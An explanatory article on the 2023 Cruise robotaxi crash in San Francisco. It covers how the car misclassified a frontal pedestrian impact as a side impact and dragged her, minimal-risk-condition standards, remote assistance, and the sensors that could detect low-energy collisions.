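# What robotaxis do after a crash: the Cruise pedestrian dragging and the limits of hazard analysis

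## What is a driverless car meant to do after a crash?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver in the car or steering it remotely. When it hits a person, its software must decide within moments whether to stay stopped or move again, and moving can injure that person a second time. In an ordinary car the driver makes this decision, but any passengers in a robotaxi have no part in the driving, and the software can act before company staff elsewhere have seen the scene. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

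Post-collision behavior is everything the vehicle does from first contact until people have taken charge of the scene. Secondary harm is further injury caused by the vehicle's response to the accident.

### How the car drives itself

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole job of driving. The definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the ADS does all the driving and copes with its own failures, but only inside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets in certain weather.

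J3016 also lists the tasks that make up driving: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. SAE International describes these tasks as operating a vehicle in an active traffic lane while it is moving or about to move. Much of what a driver does after hitting someone happens outside the car while it is stopped, and the list includes none of it.

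The ADS processes data in stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into objects with a type and a position, such as a scooter rider 40 feet ahead. Tracking links those objects from one instant to the next, so the rider is treated as the same person across frames, with a speed and a history. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The planner uses only what the earlier stages pass to it, so if tracking drops the rider, the planner cannot account for her, even if she is in plain view of a camera.

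Developers usually train perception on large sets of recordings instead of writing its rules by hand, and they often do the same for prediction. Koopman notes that Cruise used machine learning to predict where pedestrians would go. Planning varies more between companies, and some newer designs train a single network across several of these stages. Learned components tend to be most reliable in situations that resemble their training data, and recordings of a person pressed against the bumper or lying under the car are presumably scarce.

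Robotaxi companies also employ people who monitor the fleet remotely. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS keeps driving throughout, whereas in remote driving a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time. In one J3016 example, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to carry on.

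That example fits the definition, whose stated purpose is to help the trip continue. After a collision, the most useful advice may be to stay put, but it helps only if the car waits for it before moving.

### The minimal risk condition

When a robotaxi cannot or should not continue its trip, the ADS performs a fallback, a set of actions that ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE International defines the MRC as "a stable, stopped condition" that a person or an ADS can bring the vehicle to through the fallback "in order to reduce the risk of a crash".

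Two kinds of event trigger the fallback in J3016: a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably, and departure from the operational design domain. A collision in itself is neither. A crash that destroys a radar unit would count as a failure, but a car can hit a pedestrian and still have every component working.

The stated purpose of the stop is also narrow. It is to make a crash less likely, which after a collision can only mean another crash. That leaves out further injury to someone the car has already hit. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, has a slightly wider aim of reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss", which could include that injury.

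J3016 does not prescribe a particular way to stop, so the car may halt in its lane, leave the traffic lane first, or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. The glossary entry *minimal risk condition* from Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, gives two examples of vehicles reaching an MRC. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer onto the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. If a failure stops the ADS itself from working, the vehicle may have a cruder backup that stops it in its path, but J3016 does not count that as an MRC.

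The term "minimal risk condition" (MRC) is misleading because, as Koopman points out, an MRC need not carry the lowest possible risk. Koopman also notes that safety is outside J3016's stated scope, and SAE International calls the document descriptive and attaches no requirements to it. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the MRC as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and treats the term as ambiguous. The terminology is still changing. In December 2025, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a separate taxonomy of stopped conditions meant to clarify the terms used for stops (AVSC, 2025).

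Regulators have changed the term without settling what the vehicle should do. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. Draft guidance to the rules, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, does not specify how a vehicle reaches this condition or where it ends up, which could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. During the drafting, SAE observed that a manufacturer would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal (2026).

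The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original text, requires an ADS involved in a traffic accident to aim to stop the vehicle and reach an MRC. The ADS may not resume normal operation until self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe operational state. But self-checks alone can satisfy this requirement, and if they cover only the vehicle's own components, a car with a person underneath could pass them.

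### The steps after first contact

Guidance on what a driverless car should do immediately after a crash is recent. AVSC's best practice on immediate post-crash behavior (2025) divides a crash into five stages and concentrates on the one just after impact, when suitable behavior can prevent further injuries and secondary crashes. A patent application, *Systems and Methods for Crash Detection on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reduces the software's part in that stage to four steps: receive sensor data, detect a crash, identify a remedial action and carry it out. Including braking and accounting for the people at the scene brings the total to six.

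1. Detect the impact. A person weighs little beside a car, so the jolt may be faint. If nothing registers it, none of the later steps begins, and the car carries on with its trip.
2. Classify it. The software has to work out what touched the car, on which side, how hard, and where that person or object is now. A jolt alone cannot answer this, so classification leans on the tracking data from just before contact. If tracking had already lost the person, the best clue is gone.
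3. Brake. This step partly escapes the order, because a car that predicts a collision starts braking before it happens. Whether the car then brakes to a standstill, and keeps the brakes on, depends on detection and classification.
4. Hold or move. A stationary car can block traffic and invite a second collision, while a moving one endangers anybody touching it. The right choice depends on where the injured person is, and so on the classification.
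5. Call for help. The car alerts remote staff, who can look through its cameras and summon an ambulance. Without detection there is no alert. If the car is already moving when they connect, their advice comes late.
6. Hand over to responders. Police, paramedics and firefighters need a car that will not drive off while they work beside it, so this step depends on the car holding still.

The handover also needs communication in both directions. Draft UN guidance from April 2026, submitted by Britain (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), calls for an automated driving system to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road safety agents. Its examples include "stop after collision" and "move out of way", opposite commands that an officer might give at the same scene. The guidance allows manufacturers to route these instructions through remote staff or to let the officer drive the vehicle.

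Because the steps depend on one another, their errors compound. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system detects 95% of impacts with people, classifies 95% of those correctly, and chooses the right action in 95% of the correctly classified cases. It then gets all three steps right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The car could still act correctly more often than that, because an early mistake doesn't always lead to the wrong action. A car that holds still after every contact it detects will treat a trapped pedestrian correctly even if it has misclassified her as a shopping cart. Classification therefore matters more when designers make the car's response depend on what it hit.

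### What a human driver does without being asked

A competent driver gets through most of these steps without a procedure. Koopman quotes Exponent, the engineering firm that analyzed the San Francisco crash for Cruise, as conceding that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Some drivers panic or flee, but carmakers have long been able to leave these tasks to the driver. A robotaxi company has to assign each task to a piece of equipment or an employee.

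| What the driver does | What has to replace it |
|---|---|
| Feels the bump and hears the thud | Motion sensors and microphones, with software that treats a weak signal as a possible contact |
| Remembers the person who was in front of the car a second ago | Tracking that keeps a person on record after the sensors lose sight of them |
| Works out that someone who vanished at the moment of the thud may be under the car | A written rule or a trained component that connects the two events |
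| Gets out and looks underneath | Sensors that cover the space under and close to the car, or a wait until a person can look |
| Hears a bystander shout "stop" | Outside microphones and something, or someone, to interpret the sound |
| Calls an ambulance, stays, and gives a name and insurance details | An automatic alert, remote staff, and employees who travel to the scene |

The duties in the last row are the easiest to reassign because they are mostly paperwork and telephone calls. SAE International lists managing emergencies and dealing with police and emergency responders among a fleet operator's functions. In Massachusetts, under MassDOT's *Crash Protocol* for companies testing automated vehicles, the company notifies the police if necessary, helps at the scene if that is safe, and exchanges ownership and insurance details.

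Getting out to look is harder to replace. Remote staff see only what the cameras cover, and employees on the road may be many minutes away. In the first seconds after an impact, only a passenger or a passer-by can check under the car.

### Hazards, scenarios and safety cases

Engineers would consider all this in a hazard analysis, before a car goes into service. A hazard is a potential source of harm, but the main standards narrow that down, as Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. ISO 26262, the general standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, covers only harm from malfunctioning behavior, meaning that something failed or departed from its design intent. ISO 21448 adds harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, a field called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In both standards, risk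 combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

Hazard analysis is the systematic search, before deployment, for the states and actions of a system that could lead to harm. Engineers use several procedures for it, including HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment), which is part of ISO 26262, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which identifies control actions that are unsafe in a particular context. A scenario is a sequence or combination of situations that engineers check the system against. A safety case is the argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the 2026 UN rules require the manufacturer to use such a case to show that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk.

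A motorized garage door shows how these fit together. The closing door is a hazard because it can crush somebody. The designers identify this through hazard analysis and add a sensor that makes the door reverse when it touches anything. "A child runs under the door as it closes" is a scenario, and the safety case might include the results of a few thousand test closings on a dummy.

Now suppose that the child's coat has snagged on the door's edge. The door touches her, reverses as designed, and lifts her off the ground. The protective action is itself the hazard, and the testers would have found it only if they had hooked the dummy's coat to the door.

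Pulling over after a collision is an ordinary maneuver that clears the lane, but as with the reversing door, whether it is safe depends on where the injured person is. Koopman and Widen call it highly problematic for a vehicle to move before anyone has located a pedestrian it has just struck. An analysis that ends the scenario at the impact leaves out that movement, so evidence that the car pulls over safely will come from cases where nobody was under the car.

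## What happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023?

At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan Sentra with a human driver and a Cruise robotaxi stood side by side at a red light on the edge of Market Street, in downtown San Francisco. The robotaxi, a modified Chevrolet Bolt named Panini, was on the right and had nobody inside. The light turned green, and as the cars crossed Market Street, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and she ended up under it. The Nissan's driver fled. The police cited both the driver and the pedestrian but put most of the blame on the driver.

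### Where the account comes from

Almost everything public about the next few seconds comes from Cruise's own data, mostly through investigators Cruise hired. In January 2024, Cruise filed two reports as a single document with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides in the state (Cruise, 2024). The Quinn Emanuel report, written by a law firm, mainly covers who at Cruise knew what, and when. The Exponent report, attached as its appendix, is the technical analysis and the source of nearly all the timings.

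Exponent's engineers inspected the car, went through its recorded data frame by frame and questioned Cruise's staff. They relied on Cruise for the material, could not guarantee that it was complete, and did not examine the company's safety systems or culture, which were out of scope. The published copy of their report has long redactions. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Their clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out that their report omits GM's internal discussions.

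San Francisco's transit agency told the CPUC in *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) that the two reports were not "an accurate or complete accounting" of the crash or its aftermath. But its specific objections were about Cruise's good faith and the fire department's public statements, and it did not dispute any of Exponent's timings.

Two other documents help to check the reports. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), sent to the federal car-safety regulator a month after the crash, gives the company's early explanation. The other is by Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who had no new evidence but compared the two commissioned reports and merged their timelines. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise in the best possible light.

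### From the crosswalk to the final stop

Exponent set time zero at the moment the Cruise car's bumper touched the pedestrian. In the table, the speeds at −7.9 and −5.3 seconds are Koopman's readings of Exponent's graph, and the rest are Exponent's figures.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the far crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
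| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of contact; last moment when a brake command would have avoided her | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper touches her | 18.6 mph |
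| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car comes to its first stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts its pullover maneuver | rises to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates | moving |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed fault triggers a stop | moving |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The perception software worked well until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It detected her 38 seconds before contact, while she was still on the sidewalk, classified her correctly and tracked her as she walked. It correctly predicted that she would clear the Cruise car's lane, so the Cruise car kept accelerating.

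By −4.8 seconds, the ADS was predicting paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. It checked each path against the Cruise car's own route and found no conflict. According to Exponent, the planning software did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, so it could not account for where she might go afterward.

The Nissan carried her on its hood and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds. During that time the Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent, and the car last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact. It braked because its sensors registered occupied space ahead, though it had no stable record of who or what was there. It braked for a quarter of a second, which slowed it by only half a mile per hour.

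Exponent gives two conflicting times for when the Nissan braked. Its summary says the brake lights came on about 0.1 seconds after the Nissan struck the pedestrian, but its detailed reconstruction has them coming on 0.1 seconds after she came off the roof, which is 1.7 seconds later. The later time is more likely, since the reconstruction includes video frames for it and it fits the moment the Nissan stopped. If it is right, a driver watching for brake lights would have had only about one second's warning.

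The 20-foot dragging figure covers only the pullover. If the car slowed evenly after first contact, it traveled roughly 24 feet before it first stopped, with the pedestrian in front of it or beneath it.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

In a blog post announcing the two reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent concluded only that the contact "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

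The argument that a human driver could not have stopped in time is based on response and braking times. At night, drivers take roughly 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to a hazard they did not expect, and stopping from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan hit the pedestrian only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

This calculation is slightly too strict because it requires the car to be at a standstill by time zero. A braking car covers less ground, so it could still be rolling at time zero and stop short of her. Exponent's separate stopping-distance calculation accounts for this and puts the last useful brake command at −0.78 seconds. A driver who responded to the Nissan's impact in 2.0 seconds would have braked at −0.9 seconds, just in time, but one who took 2.2 seconds would have been too late. An unusually quick driver might therefore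 have avoided her, but most would not have, so Exponent's conclusion about human drivers roughly holds.

That conclusion is much harder to extend to the software, which does not need two seconds to respond. The car's cameras recorded the Nissan's impact 2.1 seconds before the deadline for braking. Exponent nevertheless concluded that contact might have been unavoidable "even if the ADS had reacted" to that impact. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and redactions cover most of the analysis between them.

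The pedestrian landed in the car's lane at −0.78 seconds, which was also the last moment at which a brake command could have stopped the car in time. Koopman argues that physics did not prevent the car from stopping in time if it had responded immediately to her presence in its lane. That is true only in a very literal sense, because the command would have had to come the instant she landed. Exponent accepts that a slightly later command would still have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

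Koopman's stronger point is about the car's speed. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car accelerated by about 8 mph. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that rule. If it had held 5.5 mph until she was out of its lane, it would have been about 15 feet further back and 8 mph slower by then. That would probably have changed what happened next, though she had left the lane safely more than two seconds before the Nissan hit her.

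Some Cruise staff defended the car by saying that nobody could have predicted the hit-and-run. After one meeting with regulators, they called the idea an "insane hypothetical". This is a reasonable defense of the car's behavior before −2.9 seconds. After that, the car no longer had to predict a collision, because one had just happened a few feet away, in view of its cameras. Slowing down then would have had little downside and required no unusual foresight.

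The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation without discussing whether the car could have started avoiding the pedestrian sooner. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) covers five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, and states that in each one the car took avoiding action but was unable to avoid contact. In the October 2 collision, that action was a slight swerve and a quarter of a second of braking.

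### Why the car moved again

Even if the first contact was unavoidable, the car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by staying where it was after it stopped. Instead, it started moving again about 0.05 seconds later because its software had recorded the impact on the wrong side of the car.

The error began with the lidar. Just before contact, the pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the sensors. Only one leg was in view, bent up and out toward the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car.

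Cruise's collision detection subsystem then used tracking data from immediately before the impact to determine where on the car it had occurred. Because that data placed the pedestrian to one side, the subsystem classified a frontal impact as a side impact. Cruise gives the same explanation in its recall report, saying the subsystem mistook the impact for a "lateral collision".

The location of the impact helped determine the car's response. According to Exponent, the subsystem estimated the severity of a collision from several inputs, including where the impact was and what the car had hit. It put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group and vulnerable road users in another. The second group also included everything else, even objects the software could not identify. For a frontal impact of this kind, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side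 impact, the response was an "outermost lane stop", Cruise's name for this pullover maneuver.

The car drove on because it was programmed to pull over after a side impact with a vulnerable road user. Its software had stopped labeling her a pedestrian, but Exponent rules this out as the cause because the subsystem treated every small object the same way as a pedestrian.

The car would probably have stayed still anyway if not for a further error in its stored map. An outermost lane stop is supposed to end in the lane nearest the curb, and the car was already in that lane, with only a bike lane to its right. But the edge of the lane was mislabeled in the map, so the ADS did not accept the place as a valid stopping point and searched for another.

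A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2024) refers to a "location error", which suggests that the car misjudged its own position. Exponent instead attributes the fault to the map's label for the lane edge, and better positioning would not have corrected a wrong label.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It says correcting either one would probably have kept the car still. If the car had classified the collision as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop. If the map had been correct, the car would already have been where it was supposed to pull over.

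Koopman considers the map error a weak excuse, because map errors are inevitable and a car has to cope with them. His main objection is that the software had recent data showing that a person nearby had probably just been hit and had then disappeared from tracking. He thinks the car should therefore have stayed where it was until remote staff cleared it to move.

A wide-angle camera on the left side of the car had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from first contact to the final stop. The ADS briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not classify or track them, and the car continued pulling over.

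Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so it was a SOTIF problem rather than a malfunction. Exponent wrote pages on whether a human driver could have avoided the first contact. Its human-factors analysis of what came after is a single sentence conceding that an alert driver would not simply have driven on.

### Was she on the hood or on the ground?

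The sources disagree about where the pedestrian was when the Cruise car reached her. Cruise wrote in the recall report that the Nissan had propelled her "onto the ground in the immediate path" of the Cruise car, and Exponent says she landed face down in the lane. But a remote assistance worker who watched the video remembered her being "flung onto hood of AV". Koopman relies on that recollection to conclude that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's hood before it ran over her.

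Exponent's timings suggest that she went to the ground rather than onto the Cruise car's hood. The left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after the bumper touched her, and a fall from a hood three feet high takes about 0.4 seconds. She could hardly have gone up onto the hood and come down again in that time. A raised leg or an arm might have struck the hood, which would explain what the worker remembered. She had also just been on the Nissan's hood, and someone watching a short clip might confuse the two.

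The pedestrian's position matters for explaining the side-impact error. According to the recall report, the defect can arise when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. If she had been on the hood, the lidar's poor view of objects near the ground would be a much weaker explanation.

### What ended the dragging

The car stopped after 20 feet because her body interfered with its wheels. At 3.8 seconds traction control activated, which Exponent attributes to the pedestrian "physically resisting the motion of the vehicle". Over the next two seconds the left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the other three. At 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the car into a degraded state, a mode for driving with a malfunction, which triggered a stop.

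According to the Quinn Emanuel report, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), a diagnostic check indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor. The check had detected a real mismatch between the wheels but wrongly attributed it to a sensor that had not failed, and this error ended the pullover. Otherwise, according to the report, the car's programming would have allowed it to continue for up to 100 feet.

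Accounts differ on which wheel was spinning. The lawyers wrote that the left rear wheel was "spinning on top of the pedestrian's leg". Koopman reads Exponent's graph as showing the left front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph during the traction control event. Readers of The Autopian objected to the lawyers' version, arguing that a Bolt's motor drives only the front wheels and so cannot spin a rear wheel.

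Both wheels were probably involved. The motor could have spun the left front wheel at 3.8 seconds while the left rear wheel, with the pedestrian's leg caught around it, turned at a different rate from the other wheels. Exponent's photograph from 3.4 seconds after contact shows her leg at the left rear wheel. If so, the lawyers correctly linked the fault that stopped the car to the left rear wheel, and their only mistake was to describe that wheel as spinning.

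The car took three seconds to stop, although Exponent calls the stop "immediate". The car never exceeded 7.7 mph during the pullover, and hard braking from that speed takes less than half a second. Koopman notes that Cruise describes the car in one degraded state as "gradually slowing to a stop", which fits the recorded times better. The system had diagnosed a faulty part rather than a trapped person, and a faulty part did not require a faster stop.

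### What remote staff saw

Within seconds, the car contacted Cruise's remote assistance workers in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona. By the time a three-second video of the collision reached their screens, the car had already classified the impact and begun to pull over, as Mathews reported in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to* (2024).

According to Koopman, the live video and audio connection began within five seconds of contact, so less than four seconds of dragging could have remained. Drivers need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a remote worker looking at a new and slightly delayed picture had little chance of stopping the car in time. Koopman therefore criticizes the design, arguing that the car would have been justified in waiting briefly for remote assistance before moving, even if it blocked traffic.

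While preparing to meet regulators, Cruise staff noted internally that the pullover was the designed response to a "minor collision", but they planned to use only the term "collision detection". Quinn Emanuel attributes the "minor" label to remote assistance. Whoever chose the label, a remote worker's judgment can't have set the car moving, because the software chose the pullover, which began 1.83 seconds after contact.

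It is still unclear what the workers understood at the time. A Cruise employee interviewed some of them on October 10 and 12, and the notes survive. The worker who remembered the pedestrian on the hood said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Neither note shows that the worker realized there was a person underneath. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two workers only after Cruise had laid them off in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. A third worker from that evening told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever asked them about the crash.

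Whatever the control room knew did not reach the managers. Three minutes after the crash, the car sent a second video, which lasted 14 seconds and ended before the pullover. It clearly showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, and it shaped the company's view of the crash for the rest of the night. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it as minor, and the team did not raise it to the most serious category until 11:31 p.m.

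A contractor found evidence of the dragging at the scene. He photographed a trail of blood, and found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind where the car finally stopped. Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of posting the photos to the usual chat channel, and the photos did not go into a database until 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise director, working from data the car had sent to remote assistance, told colleagues that the car had driven forward after first stopping. When one of them asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car, he replied, "I believe so". According to a declaration by a CPUC analyst, a Cruise manager told the CPUC later that day that the car had "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance".

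Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called 911. He credits a bystander with the call. The page he cites reproduces a fire department statement that somebody alerted dispatchers at 9:31 p.m., two minutes after the crash, but does not identify the caller. Emergency responders had arrived by 9:37, and they used the car's communication link to ask remote assistance to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

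She reached the hospital in critical condition and was later well enough to leave, according to Mathews. It is uncertain how much of her injury the pullover caused. Koopman writes that it "undoubtedly" made her injuries much worse. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit, it said only that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

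## How does a driverless car know that it has hit someone?

The Cruise car detected its collision but misjudged where the impact was and lost track of the pedestrian. After a possible collision, an ADS has to determine whether there was contact, what the car hit and with which part, and where any person it hit is now. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help with the others. A jolt can reveal a collision without showing whether the car hit a person or a trash can, and if a camera shows someone next to the bumper, it may still be unclear whether they touched it.

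### Why a pedestrian barely slows a car

Cars have had crash sensors for decades, mainly to fire airbags. An accelerometer measures how quickly the car's speed changes, and a control unit fires the airbag if the change is large and sudden enough. The patent text in InsuranceNewsNet's *Patent issued for use of vehicle dynamics to determine impact location* describes this technology as highly reliable, but only for crashes severe enough to need an airbag. Hitting a pedestrian is hardly ever that severe for the people in the car.

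Suppose a 1,700 kg car is moving at 8.3 m/s (18.6 mph), the speed at which the Cruise car reached the pedestrian. It hits a 70 kg person, and the two continue at a common speed, v. Their total momentum, which is mass times velocity, stays the same:

1,700 × 8.3 = (1,700 + 70) × v

This gives the car and the person a common speed of 7.97 m/s. The person goes from a standstill to almost 18 mph in a fraction of a second, while the car loses only about 0.33 m/s, or 0.7 mph. Hard braking at 8 m/s² slows the car by the same amount in about 0.04 seconds.

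Airbags typically fire when a car loses about 8 to 10 mph, more than ten times as much. Event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash, have a lower threshold. US and UN rules require them to store data when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h (5 mph) within 0.15 seconds. By the formula above, the car would have to hit the person at about 126 mph to lose 5 mph.

Crash tests and real collisions show that hitting a pedestrian can change a car's speed very little. Weyde (2025), who reconstructs accidents, reported in *Need for a biofidelic dummy to determine triggers for Event Data Recording* that hitting 80 kg dummies built to move like a human body never changed a car's speed by more than 8 km/h in 0.15 seconds. Weyde also described a Volkswagen that killed a pedestrian at 100 km/h (62 mph). Its speed changed by only about 6 km/h, perhaps partly because of braking, and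 its standard recorder stored nothing. An ADS that relied on thresholds like these could kill someone without registering a crash.

Lowering the threshold would not work, because a car that reacted to every loss of 0.33 m/s would react whenever it braked. A more useful signal is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up to 8 m/s², the jerk is 40 m/s³. In tests by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which Weyde presented, impacts with a dummy stood out with a jerk of more than 500 m/s³ within 4 milliseconds and more than 1,200 m/s³ within 10 milliseconds. Above 15 km/h (9 mph), the impacts were clearly recognizable in the acceleration data.

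These results are encouraging, but the pedestrian dummies were standing, and some of the strongest jerk came from a second impact, when the hip struck the hood. Someone already lying in the road, like the pedestrian in San Francisco, would not cause that second impact. Weyde also expects a jerk threshold to miss some impacts, though fewer than the current threshold does.

Crash sensors and the rules for recording crashes are both starting to change. The patent *Combined acceleration sensor for high-G and low-G crash detection* (2026) describes a sensor specifically for autonomous vehicles, with one element for violent crashes and another for gentler knocks. In April 2026 a UN working group discussed a proposal to make event data recorders capture collisions with vulnerable road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*.

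### Other evidence of contact

Some cars have sensors in the front bumper that respond directly when the car hits a pedestrian. In one type, the impact squeezes an air-filled hose behind the bumper cover and raises the pressure inside. In the German tests, a hose like this clearly registered an impact with a dummy at just 10 km/h (6 mph), but Weyde notes that few cars have one. The patent *Two dimensional pedestrian impact sensing* describes another design, which uses two sensors on a metal bumper to measure how the metal resonates after an impact.

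Carmakers fit and tune bumper sensors mainly to raise the hood, which cushions the pedestrian's head. GM's pedestrian impact detection system works only between 14 and 31 mph. A sensor with those limits would have been active when the Cruise car reached the pedestrian, but not during the pullover, which peaked at 7.7 mph. Bumper sensors can also miss a glancing blow to a rounded corner or a person low enough to pass beneath them, and a traffic cone can set them off.

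An impact also makes a sound that travels through the bodywork. Continental's *Sensitive Sensing* describes a system, shown in 2020, that picks up this sound during slow maneuvers such as automated parking, typically using two to twelve sensors. The system can then trigger an immediate emergency stop.

A system that relies on ordinary microphones on the outside of the car can misclassify a nearby noise, such as a slamming car door, as an impact. The patent *Detecting vehicle impacts based on interior microphones* (2026) describes a design that compares the volume inside and outside the car. A blow to the car is about equally loud in both places, whereas the cabin muffles the sound of a door slamming across the street. The system might still misclassify a pothole as an impact, since the thud also reaches the cabin through the car's structure.

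Any sensor that responds to shaking also responds to potholes. In the Volvo patent application *Low-Impact Collision Detection*, Albinsson, Angelis and Yang (2021) propose comparing the acceleration of the car's body with the body's position relative to each wheel. A pothole should affect both, while a knock on the door shakes the body without moving it much relative to the wheels. The granted version, *Low-impact collision detection*, also covers a threshold that varies with the car's speed and a model trained on past collisions and non-collisions.

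This comparison has a serious weakness. When a wheel runs over a person, the suspension moves much as it would over a speed bump, so the software could misclassify the most dangerous kind of contact as a rough road.

Wheel-speed sensors, which cars already have for their anti-lock brakes, may detect such a contact. The Exponent report in Cruise's filing records an anti-lock braking event as the front wheel ran over the pedestrian, before the traction control event and the wheel-speed mismatch. Ice or wet leaves could explain any one of these signals, but all three are much harder to explain harmlessly when they occur within six seconds of a pedestrian disappearing in front of the car. The car can use that combination only if its engineers have written software to look for it.

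### Where was the impact, and what did the car hit?

The car's motion helps show where the impact was. A frontal impact slows the car, a side impact pushes it sideways, and an off-center impact also rotates it, which a gyroscope measures. These effects are small when the car hits a pedestrian, and braking or steering can hide them. The Cruise car was doing both at the moment of contact.

Sensors spread around the bodywork can detect a collision more directly, because the shaking is usually strongest near the point of impact. *Distributed Vehicle Body Sensors for Event Detection* (2022), a patent application, describes dividing the car into regions such as the bumpers and doors. The software treats a shock in one region, or in several neighboring ones, as a likely light collision. It can ignore a similar shock across many regions, leaving severe crashes to the main detection system. According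 to the application, the sensors on modern cars and autonomous vehicles at the time could not reliably detect slow contacts or contacts with light objects. Inventors have an incentive to stress the faults of existing equipment, but the momentum calculation supports this claim.

Robotaxi companies have also worked on this problem. *Low-Energy Impact Collision Detection* (Josephs, Bates and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from Zoox, focuses on relatively low-energy collisions involving an autonomous vehicle.

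None of these sensors can easily distinguish a person from a sandbag of the same weight. To do so, the ADS relies on the objects it was tracking before the impact. If a tracked pedestrian's position meets the outline of the car just as the accelerometers register a jolt, the car has probably hit that pedestrian. This inference identifies both what was hit and where on the car, but it depends on accurate tracking. Near a front corner, an error of a few inches can cause the ADS to classify a frontal impact as a side impact.

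Tracking can also show where the other sensors should check for contact. *Low Impact Detection for Automated Driving Vehicles* (Kanzler, 2022) describes a system in which the driving sensors identify a possible collision and the vehicle's safety sensors then determine whether it happened. One version uses cameras to identify the part of the car at risk, then selects the accelerometers, pressure sensors or microphones best suited to check that part.

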